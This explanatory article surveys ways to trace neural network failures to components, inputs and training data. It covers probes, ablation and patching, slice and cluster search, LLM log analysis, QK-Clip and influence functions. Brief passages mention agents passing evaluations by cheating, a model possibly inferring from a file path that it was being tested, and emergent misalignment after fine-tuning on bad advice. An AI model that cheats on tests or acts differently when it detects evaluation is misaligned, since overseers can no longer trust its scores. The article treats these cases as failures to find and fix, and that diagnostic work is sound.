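# Locating failure-causing components in neural networks from large logs and evaluation datasets

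## What does it mean to trace a model's failure to one of its parts?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network does well on examples. Developers choose the design, the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows, so there is no faulty line of code to find when a language model gives a wrong answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people know about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to close this gap by studying a network's internal parts.

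Tracing failures is one practical use of interpretability research. A developer has a set of cases in which the model failed and a larger set in which it did not, and wants to know which internal parts contributed to the difference. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a history of the field, recounts that in 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams could still inspect every weight of their networks by eye. Networks soon became too large for this. The usual approach now is to search statistically for the parts whose activity correlates with failure, and then to experiment on the few that stand out.

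### The parts of a network

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the ones it receives. The numbers the network computes for a given input are called its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

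Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one position in such a vector, so a neuron's activation is a single number. An attention head is a unit within a layer that carries information from one token position to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun, and its output is a whole vector.

Few of these parts have a single function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A concept may instead correspond to a direction, a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. One way to look for such directions is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a large set of units, called SAE latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Latents are often easier to label than neurons, but the reconstruction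 is imperfect, and the latents are not guaranteed to match the concepts the original network uses.

"Component" is the common word for all of these: any internal part that a researcher can measure and alter.

### What the logs hold

Training logs consist mostly of numbers. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), which describes the training of small Romanian language models, lists training and validation loss (a measure of prediction error), gradient norms (how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights), learning rate, speed, memory use and the model's configuration. Even the 32 small training runs in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) produced 11,718,752 records, one for each weight update.

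Each log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, records the model, the settings, the token counts and any error, along with the input, output, target answer and score for every sample (*Log Files*, Inspect documentation). One file can run to several gigabytes. Published results are often much less detailed. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which collected results for 22,235 models in a shared format, notes that evaluators often reduce their results to aggregate scores. An aggregate score is useless for tracing a failure to a component because it does not identify the questions that the model got wrong.

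Deployment logs come from real users. WildChat-4.8M is a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users agreed to the collection in return for free access. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) lists its contents: the full exchange, the model, the time, the number of turns, the language, moderation results (including flags for toxic content), the country and a scrambled IP address. No field records whether an answer was right, so anyone studying wrong answers has to label them first.

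None of these lists includes activations, mainly because of their size. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that text takes 2 bytes per token, while the activations needed to train its autoencoders take about 8,000 bytes per token, 4,096 times as much. The experiments in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) saved internal states during generation, which slowed the models substantially and produced about 3 terabytes of files.

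Researchers therefore keep the text and run it through the model again when they need the activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), the models first write their answers at full speed, and a single later pass over each prompt and its answer yields the activations at the chosen positions. This works because the computation at each token in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it, so one pass over the finished text reproduces the states the model went through while writing. This method requires the model's weights. The chatbots behind the original *WildChat* (2024) ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid interface, so an outsider can read those conversations but cannot recover the activations that produced them.

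### From a log to a few candidates

Researchers first decide what counts as a failure and label each record accordingly. They then screen the components by giving each one an easily computed score for how closely its activity is associated with failure. High-scoring components become candidates. Localisation narrows these down further, for example from a layer to a few heads within it, and succeeds only if a causal test then shows that the chosen components affect failure more than comparable ones do.

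Screening first is useful because testing every component by experiment takes far more runs of the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, which gives 100,352 neurons if we count only the outputs of its layers. Switching off one neuron at a time on 1,000 failed prompts would take about 100 million runs. A single run on a prompt is enough to record the activations of all these neurons, so recording them for 10,000 prompts takes 10,000 runs.

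Larger models widen the gap. *AtP* (2024) describes state-of-the-art models as having billions of parts or more, and offers a gradient-based shortcut that estimates the effect of every part from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that such estimates can be badly wrong because they treat the network's response as linear. They are useful for choosing which parts to test, but the tests still have to be run.

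Three interventions do most of that testing:

- Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting its activation to zero, to its average or to a value from another input.
- Activation patching runs the model on two inputs, one that produces the behaviour and one that does not, and copies a component's activation from one run into the other. If the behaviour changes, the component carried something that mattered.
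- Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model is generating. Researchers have, for example, amplified a direction that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge.

### One neuron and 10,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are failures. A researcher reruns the prompts, records the activations and finds one neuron that is active on 600 of the failures and on 900 of the 9,000 successes.

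| | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| Neuron inactive | 400 | 8,100 | 4.7% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

The model fails 8.5 times as often when the neuron is active. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that wide in 10,000 independent answers, although it does produce smaller gaps when a screen covers very many neurons. The neuron's activity can already be used to predict failures, but only crudely, since it misses 400 failures and 60% of the failures it predicts do not occur.

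The neuron may also cause the failures, by disturbing the computation in later layers. But every number in the table would be the same if the neuron only responded to prompt length and had no effect on the answer. Suppose 1,500 of the prompts are long, and the neuron is active on exactly those. The model fails on them because an attention head elsewhere stops attending to the instruction at the beginning, and no later component uses the neuron's output in a way that affects the answer.

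More study of the log may not help. The neuron is active on every long prompt, so the researcher can't compare long prompts with and without its activity. Even where that comparison is possible, it only controls for length, and some other, unrecorded property of the prompts could be causing the failures. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a correlation is equally consistent with one thing causing the other and with a third thing causing both, and that an intervention can tell these cases apart.

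So the researcher sets the neuron to zero and runs the 1,500 prompts again. If the neuron accounts for the whole difference, the failure rate on these prompts should fall to about 4.7%, or about 70 failures instead of 600. If it only responds to length, about 600 failures should remain. The result could well be in between. A drop to 450, for example, would suggest that the neuron contributes to some of the failures and that the rest have another source.

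When researchers switch off an attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, as Mueller and colleagues note, so an ablation with no effect does not prove that the component played no part. If failures do fall, that is weak evidence that the component caused them when switching off a random neuron produces the same fall, so a careful test includes that comparison.

### Predicting, contributing, explaining

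Three different claims are in play here, and each needs its own evidence.

A component *predicts* a failure if its activity helps to tell failures from successes. The table is enough to show this. Researchers often make this kind of claim using a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Mueller and colleagues warn that probes return many false positives, since activations can correlate with a concept without influencing what the model does. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, that the components where a behaviour is most visible are not always those where an intervention is most effective.

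A component *contributes causally* to a failure if changing it changes how often the model fails. Only an intervention can support this claim, and only for the prompts and the kind of change that the researcher tried. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If altering some activations makes a model refuse more often, then intervening on them affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new attempts to get around it.

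*Explaining* the failure requires still more. An explanation of the example would cover what the neuron responds to, what later layers do with its output, and why the answer is wrong as a result. It should also hold for prompts nobody has tried yet. A developer may not need all this, because knowing where to intervene can be enough to edit or steer a model.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, a small study of physics problems, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote families of four prompts that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They counted a family as a failure if the irrelevant detail cut the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 70 of 140 families.

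A probe on the activations at layer 18 predicted which families these were with an AUROC of 0.760. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier that used only the uncertainty of the model's output, with no access to its internals, reached 0.727, and the two performed about equally well in the study's own comparison. The probe's success alone therefore gives little reason to blame layer 18 or any other part.

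Mishra and colleagues found evidence of a causal contribution by knocking out four attention heads at layer 16 on 20 families with strong effects. They measured how much of the drop in confidence this removed, on a scale where 1.0 means all of it. The average was 1.870, against 0.021 for random perturbations of the same size. This is good evidence that the heads matter on those 20 families. But a value well above 1.0 means the knockout overshot and reversed the drop, so it did not simply remove a fault. How the heads let an irrelevant number disturb the answer remains unknown.

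Components are only one place to look for the origin of a failure. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes work that traces behaviour to features of the input, to the training data and to internal components. A failure can have all three origins at once. In the example, the prompts may be long, the training data may have contained few long documents, and a particular head may lose the instruction. Each origin suggests a different repair: shorter prompts, more data or a change to the head. The inputs are the easiest to examine, because any log that keeps individual samples already contains them.

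## Which kinds of input does the model fail on?

A failure pattern is a kind of input, describable in words, on which the model fails more often than on other inputs. Trigonometry questions are a failure pattern if the model generally scores low on them, whereas one wrong answer about trigonometry is a failed case. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measure a pattern in two ways. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall under the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers under the pattern divided by the number of right ones. In the earlier example of the neuron, "long prompts" has a coverage of 60% and an error ratio of 0.67 (600 failures to 900 successes). A developer wants both to be high, but a very broad pattern such as "complex problem solving" may cover most errors while also including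 many questions the model gets right.

Patterns in the inputs seldom account for all of a model's errors. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the educational standard each tests, and looked for standards on which a model got at least one problem in three wrong. They found five for GPT-3.5-Turbo, containing 37.6% of its errors, and one for GPT-4o, containing 11.2%. The remaining errors may follow a pattern that the standards don't capture, or no pattern.

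### Errors already in the log

Every search for patterns starts from records marked as failures or successes, and some of the marks are wrong. The grader is often another language model. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by the UK AI Security Institute and others, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn that such graders can give higher scores to longer answers, or to answers from models similar to themselves. These graders also sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. Simpler methods can also miss cases. When the same researchers searched for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they missed refusals phrased differently.

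Grading errors that fall evenly on all inputs blur the patterns, but errors concentrated on one kind of input are worse because they create a pattern unrelated to the model. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models, such as Alpaca 13B, on one group of prompts about communication in sensitive contexts. Many of these prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over ones that refused.

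The test environment can also be at fault. An agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) may fail because a program it needs is missing. It may also pass by cheating. CAISI, a US government centre, describes using AI transcript analysis to find and fix such cases in its own tests in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. These problems are common. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, checked 120 combinations of a benchmark and a possible fault in its procedure, and found the fault in 34.

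Duplicates make a pattern look better supported than it is. Dubois and colleagues use an evaluation in which an agent attempts 40 security challenges ten times each. The log has 400 samples but only 40 tasks, so one broken task can add ten very similar failures. Deployment logs have the same problem when many users paste in the same prompt. Standard statistical tests assume independent records, so they will overstate the evidence for a pattern in these logs. Held-out data doesn't help if copies of a prompt are on both sides of the split, so the data has to be split by prompt or task, with all copies on one side.

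User reports are a biased sample of failures. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers about programming and 1,000 about medicine. Programmers report 200 of the errors because they notice when their code crashes, while patients report only 20 because they rarely find out that an answer was wrong. Programming then looks ten times as bad as medicine, although the chatbot made the same number of errors in both.

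A developer who keeps only the failed cases can't calculate a failure rate. If half of the failures involve long prompts, that means little until we know how many of the successes do too. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A search tool that returns only the misclassified 10% could convince its user that the model always fails on such photographs.

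### Searching recorded attributes

The oldest of the three main methods works on logs where each input already has attributes, such as language, topic or country. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, which searches combinations of these attributes. A slice is the set of records that meet one or more conditions, such as "country = Germany and gender = male".

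For each slice, the program compares the model's average loss with its average loss on all the other records. It applies a t-test to see whether chance could explain the difference, and then calculates an effect size:

φ = √2 × (average loss on the slice − average loss on the rest) / √(variance on the slice + variance on the rest)

An effect size of 1 means the two groups' averages are one standard deviation apart. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The program needs both tests because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large log.

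Chung and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000.

| Slice | Records | Average loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The model does worse on people in professional occupations than on men, but the effect size is larger for men because their comparison group is all women, on whom the model does unusually well.

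The number of slices grows quickly with each added condition. Ten attributes with five values each give 50 slices with one condition, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three. Slice Finder therefore starts with single conditions and adds more only as needed. If "country = Germany" already qualifies, it doesn't report the narrower slices inside it. Among thousands of slices some will look bad by chance, so it also uses a procedure to limit false discoveries. *AutoSlicer* (2022) extended this kind of search to larger datasets, partly by ignoring slices below a minimum size.

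Attribute search produces patterns that people can read and check. But it can only find patterns in recorded attributes, and photographs and chatbot conversations come with few useful ones.

### Clustering inputs by similarity

Later methods do not need recorded attributes. They turn each input into an embedding, a vector placed so that similar inputs lie close together, and look for regions where errors are dense. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example involving chest drains, which doctors insert to treat collapsed lungs and which X-ray archives may have no field for. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to rely on the drains, and often made errors on patients without one.

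Domino first embeds the images with a network such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, in which each image belongs to one of several clusters. Each cluster has its own centre and spread in the embedding space, and its own mix of correct labels and of the tested model's predictions. Images in a cluster therefore tend to look alike and to be ones the tested model gets wrong in the same way. A tunable weight sets how much the errors count relative to the resemblance. Finally, Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the result.

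To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, by making a subgroup rare in the training data, tying it to a misleading clue or giving it wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On the slices with a misleading clue, however, it did worse than a baseline that only grouped images by correct label and prediction.

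Plumb and colleagues wanted a test in which they knew every weakness of the model. They generated simple images of squares, circles and other shapes and mislabelled certain kinds in training, so that the model would fail on exactly those kinds. They made 100 such models, each with one to three blindspots, and later did the same with photographs. They compared four tools, including their own, PlaneSpot.

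| Method | Blindspots found, synthetic images | False discoveries, synthetic images | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

All four tools did much worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed the criterion for a match there. The researchers could not measure false discoveries for photographs, because a model trained on real images probably has weaknesses that nobody planted. The tools also missed more blindspots when a model had several, often because they merged two into one, and a real model is likely to have many.

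The low false discovery rates in the table don't apply to the conclusions people draw from the clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the detector's errors. The students wrote 180 hypotheses. The researchers found at least 15 matching images for 136 of these, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on such images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.

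Only 51% of the students' hypotheses were correct (73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors). The difference between PlaneSpot and random errors was not statistically significant. Hypotheses were no more reliable when the group fitted its description well. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the student's description, 60% of hypotheses were right, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suspect that because the tools look for errors, they may return the failed photographs from a group on which the model mostly succeeds. The three students who saw the same group all gave equivalent descriptions in only a quarter of cases.

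### Having language models read the log

Since 2025, researchers have used language models for much of this work, as these can read text without recorded attributes and describe what they find. Researchers still use clustering, but now often apply it to descriptions of the inputs or of the failures.

In EvalTree, for example, a language model describes the skill that each benchmark question requires, without mentioning the question's content. EvalTree embeds these descriptions, clusters them, and keeps splitting the clusters until it has a tree that runs from broad skills down to single questions. A language model then names each branch. On a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships, a difference that the overall score does not show.

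The program reports a branch as a weakness if the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on that branch and on every sufficiently large sub-branch. If a model does badly on algebra only because of abstract algebra, the program moves down to abstract algebra. Zeng and colleagues did not correct for the number of branches they tested, but they checked the results on questions not used in the search. Models generally scored below the threshold on new questions in the weak branches, including those from a different maths benchmark. Training on synthetic problems written for the weak branches raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on problems written for maths in general.

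Agents produce much longer records. One hundred tasks with ten runs each produce millions of tokens, too many for most people to read. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the research organisation Transluce that uses language models to summarise, search and cluster transcripts. In the walkthrough in Transluce's *Search and clustering*, the user filters the log to failed runs, asks a language model to look for problems in the agent's environment, and clusters the answers to find the most common ones. A language model can also notice things that no one would have created a field for. For example, *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a post about Docent, describes GPT-4o repeatedly failing a task and then writing nonsense about "chestnut facts".

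Systems from 2026 add more checks:

- *BankerToolBench* (2026) asks a language model for the earliest step at which an agent did something clearly wrong, since one early mistake can cause many later ones. People then help to turn the descriptions into fixed categories.
- *LoLBench* (2026) detects 18 of its 24 kinds of failure by fixed rules and uses a language model for the other six. If an agent never opened a file that the correct solution changes, for example, the rule flags a suspected failure to find the right code, which still needs further analysis.
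- *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests every description against the most similar failures outside the group. It accepts the description only if it fits all the failures inside and none of these neighbours.

All three concentrate on failures, which is not enough to show how failed runs differ from successful ones. "The agent did not check its work" may describe 80% of failed runs, but it may also describe 80% of successful runs. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents that work together, addresses this problem. A language model described what went wrong in 700 failed conversations. The researchers clustered the descriptions into sixteen themes and condensed these into four stages at which a conversation can break down. Separate language-model judges then assessed every run, including the successful ones, for breakdowns at each stage. Three experts who did not know the verdicts checked the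 judges' work.

Stringham and colleagues compared the older and newer approaches on failure patterns already known from the labels in their datasets. A second language model scored how well the best generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the failed questions and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 depending on the model and dataset. An embedding method from 2023 never scored above 3.25. The researchers thought descriptions scoring 3 often leave out something important and can mislead.

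GPT-4o usually did worse when it was given the successes as well as the failures. This is weak evidence for leaving the successes out, because the score counts only the best match for each known pattern, so adding false patterns doesn't lower it.

### When the association reverses

Even a correctly measured association can be misleading. Suppose a developer suspects that attached documents cause failures, and the log contains 1,000 prompts with an attachment and 1,000 without.

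| | With attachment | Without attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90 failures in 900 (10%) | 5 failures in 100 (5%) |
| Maths | 60 failures in 100 (60%) | 360 failures in 900 (40%) |
| All prompts | 150 failures in 1,000 (15%) | 365 failures in 1,000 (36.5%) |

Prompts with an attachment fail twice as often as those without one among summaries, and one and a half times as often among maths prompts, but less than half as often overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most attachments come with requests for summaries, which the model fails on less often than maths. The totals therefore mainly reflect the difference between summaries and maths. A search that used only the bottom row would miss the link between attachments and failure, and might report "no attachment" as the failure pattern.

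Comparing within tasks is better here because the task affects both whether people attach something and how often the model fails. But splitting the data is not always right. If attachments caused failures by making the model's answers too long, comparing only answers of equal length would hide the effect. A developer can also split the data only by what the log records.

### Changing one thing in the prompt

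Experimenting on the inputs avoids much of this difficulty. The developer takes prompts from the log, makes a second version of each that differs only in the suspected attribute, and runs the model on both. Everything else about the prompt, including properties that nobody recorded, stays the same within each pair.

Say the developer takes 500 prompts without an attachment and adds an irrelevant one-page document to each.

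| | Fails without attachment | Succeeds without attachment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails with attachment** | 100 | 60 |
| **Succeeds with attachment** | 20 | 320 |

The failure rate rises from 24% (120 of 500) without the document to 32% (160 of 500) with it. The evidence for an effect comes from the 80 pairs in which only one version failed. In 60 of these, the version with the document failed, and in 20, the version without it did. If the document made no difference, the split should be about even, and one this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. However, 100 of the 160 prompts that fail with the document also fail without it.

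It is still unclear what about the attachment causes the failures. Pasting the same text into the message would show whether the extra length is enough to cause them. The developer should also run each version several times if the model's answers vary, and hide from the grader which version it is marking. Some attributes are hard to change alone. Translating a prompt into Romanian, for example, also changes its length and tokens.

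Mishra, Sharma and Kumar's physics problems are paired prompts of this sort, differing only in an irrelevant detail. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* applies the same idea to the testing procedure. It tests models on the same questions with and without worked examples in the prompt, and compares two scoring methods. Because the questions stay the same, they can't be the cause of a difference between two such runs.

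Published analyses of logs often stop before this step. *Introducing Docent* says that firm conclusions need such experiments and that little infrastructure for them exists. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, contained a file path with the word "benchmark", from which the model could have inferred that it was being tested. Renaming the folder and rerunning the tasks would show whether this affected the results.

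### Why a narrow pattern helps the search for components

A component that causes one kind of failure is harder to find in a log that mixes many kinds. Suppose a log has 1,000 failures with ten causes, each responsible for 100 failures, and a neuron is involved in only one of those causes. The neuron is active on 80% of the 100 failures from that cause and on 10% of all other answers, right or wrong. Across the whole log, it is active on 17% of failures and 10% of successes, a difference that is easy to overlook among 100,000 neurons. If the developer first isolates the 100 relevant failures, the neuron is active on 80% of them, compared with 10% of successes.

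The paired prompts are also useful for activation patching, which works with two inputs. If the two prompts differ in topic, length and wording, activations will differ throughout the network for reasons unrelated to the failure, so a pair that differs in only one attribute leaves fewer differences to investigate. A precise description of the failing inputs also gives the developer something to look for in the training data.

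People must be able to apply the description to new prompts. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people the failure patterns of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 18 of them got better at predicting its errors. But on questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. A researcher who sorts prompts by an equally loose description will mix different failures together again, and the figure for the neuron in the example will drop back towards 17%.

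## What can training records and training data reveal about a failure's origin?

Training can go wrong in two ways. It may become unstable, so that the loss suddenly jumps or stops falling. Measurements that developers log for each layer or attention head may then show where the instability began. Training may also run smoothly while the model learns something its developers didn't want, such as complying with harmful requests. The loss curve then looks normal because the model has learned its examples well, so researchers have to look for the origin in the examples.

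### Measurements for each layer and head

The loss is a single number for the whole model, so it shows when training went wrong but not in which part of the model. Developers also log measurements for individual parts, such as each layer's gradient norm and activation size, and the largest attention logit in each head. A problem in one layer soon spreads to others, so the measurement that changed first is usually the most informative.

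A failure's cause may lie outside the network. In one experiment in *Musec* (2026), which compares training methods for small language models, the loss spiked near step 400 under every method. At that point the training script raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and widened the attention window. Someone who examined only the layers could have blamed whichever one changed first.

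Such a reading can lead to a particular component, as it can with attention logits. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The logit for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax then converts a token's logits into weights that add up to 1. For example, if a token can attend to only two tokens and the logits are 2 and 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. If the logits are 20 and 10, the first weight is 99.995%. A head with very large logits may therefore put almost all its attention on one token. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) links runaway growth in the logits to sudden spikes in the gradients.

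The developers of Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion weights, used the largest logit in each head as a warning signal, as they describe in *Kimi K2* (2025). For head h, this is

S_h = max (q_i · k_j) / √d

where q_i and k_j are the query and key of any two tokens in the same training text, and the maximum covers a whole batch of texts. The developers had chosen an optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights) called Muon, because it learns more from the same data than the usual one, AdamW. But when they trained a 53-billion-weight model with Muon, the largest logit quickly passed 1,000. Logits of that size usually bring loss spikes, and occasionally training diverges altogether.

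An inequality narrows the problem down further:

|q_i · k_j| ≤ ‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖ ‖W_q‖ ‖W_k‖

Here x_i and x_j are the vectors that enter the head, W_q and W_k are the weight matrices that turn them into queries and keys, and the double bars stand for size. The model normalises the incoming vectors, which keeps them from growing, so the growth must come mainly from the two matrices.

The remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks those matrices. After each update, if a head's largest logit, S_h, exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies only that head's query and key weights by √(100/S_h), though some of the weights in Kimi K2 need slightly different treatment. If S_h is 400, for example, QK-Clip halves both sets of weights, which returns the logit to 100. About 500 of the model's 3,904 heads (12.7%) exceeded the limit at least once during the first 70,000 steps. After that, clipping was no longer needed.

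Recording this number for every head adds little overhead. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, explains that the attention code already tracks the largest logits to compute softmax, so the developers only had to save one number per head.

Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The developers report no full-size run without QK-Clip, so this doesn't show that the clip prevented a spike. For their controlled comparison, they trained a model with 3 billion weights once with plain Muon and once with the clip at a stricter limit of 30. The loss curves were almost the same, and the clipped model did not do significantly worse on later tests. This is good evidence that clipping is harmless, but it doesn't show whether clipping prevents instability, because the plain run evidently had none.

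Other developers have since compared training with and without QK-Clip more directly. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a vision model for driving whose loss spiked without QK-Clip and stayed smooth with it. In the *Musec* experiments, the clip made Muon steadier, but the loss still oscillated, and at the highest learning rate two of the three models failed to converge even with the clip. So large logits are probably only one of several causes of instability.

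*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) uses matched training runs to investigate why the logits grow. A few heads began to dominate during the training of a language model with an experimental design. An ordinary model trained with Muon had the same problem, so the new design was not the cause. Changing only the normalisation of queries and keys, from one that covers a whole layer to one for each head, consistently suppressed the growth. The report attributes the growth to whole-layer normalisation, which limits only the combined size of a layer's heads and so lets a few of them become very large.

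Healthy components can also produce high readings. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a model in which a logit limit of 100 would have shrunk about 27 healthy heads. These heads were attention sinks, which place much of their attention on one fixed token, and their logits were large but not growing. The researchers instead compared each head with its own past by setting its limit at 1.1 times the largest logit from its first ten steps.

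### Odd pairings in the training data

Developers usually fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of good responses. The model can pick up unintended habits from these examples, and those habits can lead to bad answers. Most bad answers are unrelated to instability.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such habits in Tulu-3, a model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 prompts and responses from its training data through a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a sparse autoencoder that had labels for about 61,500 of its latents. They used the latents only to label the text, recording which ones were active anywhere in each prompt or response, so a single pass over the data checks for tens of thousands of properties.

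They then looked for latents in the prompts that tended to occur with particular latents in the responses. Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

where p(i) and p(j) are the shares of texts in which each latent is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which both are. The value is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose one latent is active on 1% of prompts and another on 1% of responses. Chance would bring them together in 0.01% of cases. If they actually occur together in 0.5%, the NPMI is 0.74. To avoid obvious results, the method ignores pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet".

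In the Tulu-3 data, latents for maths, lists and LaTeX (a format for typesetting formulas) in the prompt co-occurred with latents for "hope" in the response. The researchers read the examples and found maths answers containing the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model that read the same data had not noticed this. The sentence came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training responses.

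Jiang and colleagues tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit by identifying five features that these prompts might share and writing new prompts that varied them. Tulu-3 produced the sentence, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It even produced it on some coding questions with these features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned from the same base model, never produced it.

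This is strong evidence that the prompt features trigger the sentence. The evidence linking the sentence to the training data is less direct, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differs from Tulu-3 in all its fine-tuning, not only in these examples. Still, the sentence is so peculiar that another source is hard to imagine.

### Influence functions

Searching for a shared phrase does not help when the training examples and the failures look different. Models fine-tuned on bad career advice, for instance, also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines which of the bad examples contribute most to it.

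The direct way to measure one example's contribution is to train the model again without it, which is hopeless for thousands of examples. An influence function estimates the result from the model that already exists:

dφ/dw_m = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z_m)

The left side is the change in a behaviour φ when training example m counts for slightly more. The terms on the right are:

- θ* stands for the network's weights after training.
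- ∇φ(θ*) is the gradient of the behaviour, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase φ fastest.
- ∇ℓ(θ*, z_m) is the gradient of the loss on example z_m. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce this loss, which is why the formula begins with a minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the whole training set. It measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the changes that the rest of the data would resist most.

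If a network has two weights, with ∇φ = (1, 1), ∇ℓ = (−2, −2) and a diagonal H with entries 10 and 1, then H⁻¹∇ℓ = (−0.2, −2) and the influence is 0.2 + 2 = 2.2. The training example pushes equally on both weights, but nearly all of its influence comes through the second because the rest of the training data constrain the first more tightly. The influence is positive, so removing the example should reduce the behaviour.

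For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it with methods such as EK-FAC. The influence-function formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely exactly true of a large network. Because the formula scores training examples one at a time, it can't show how they interact.

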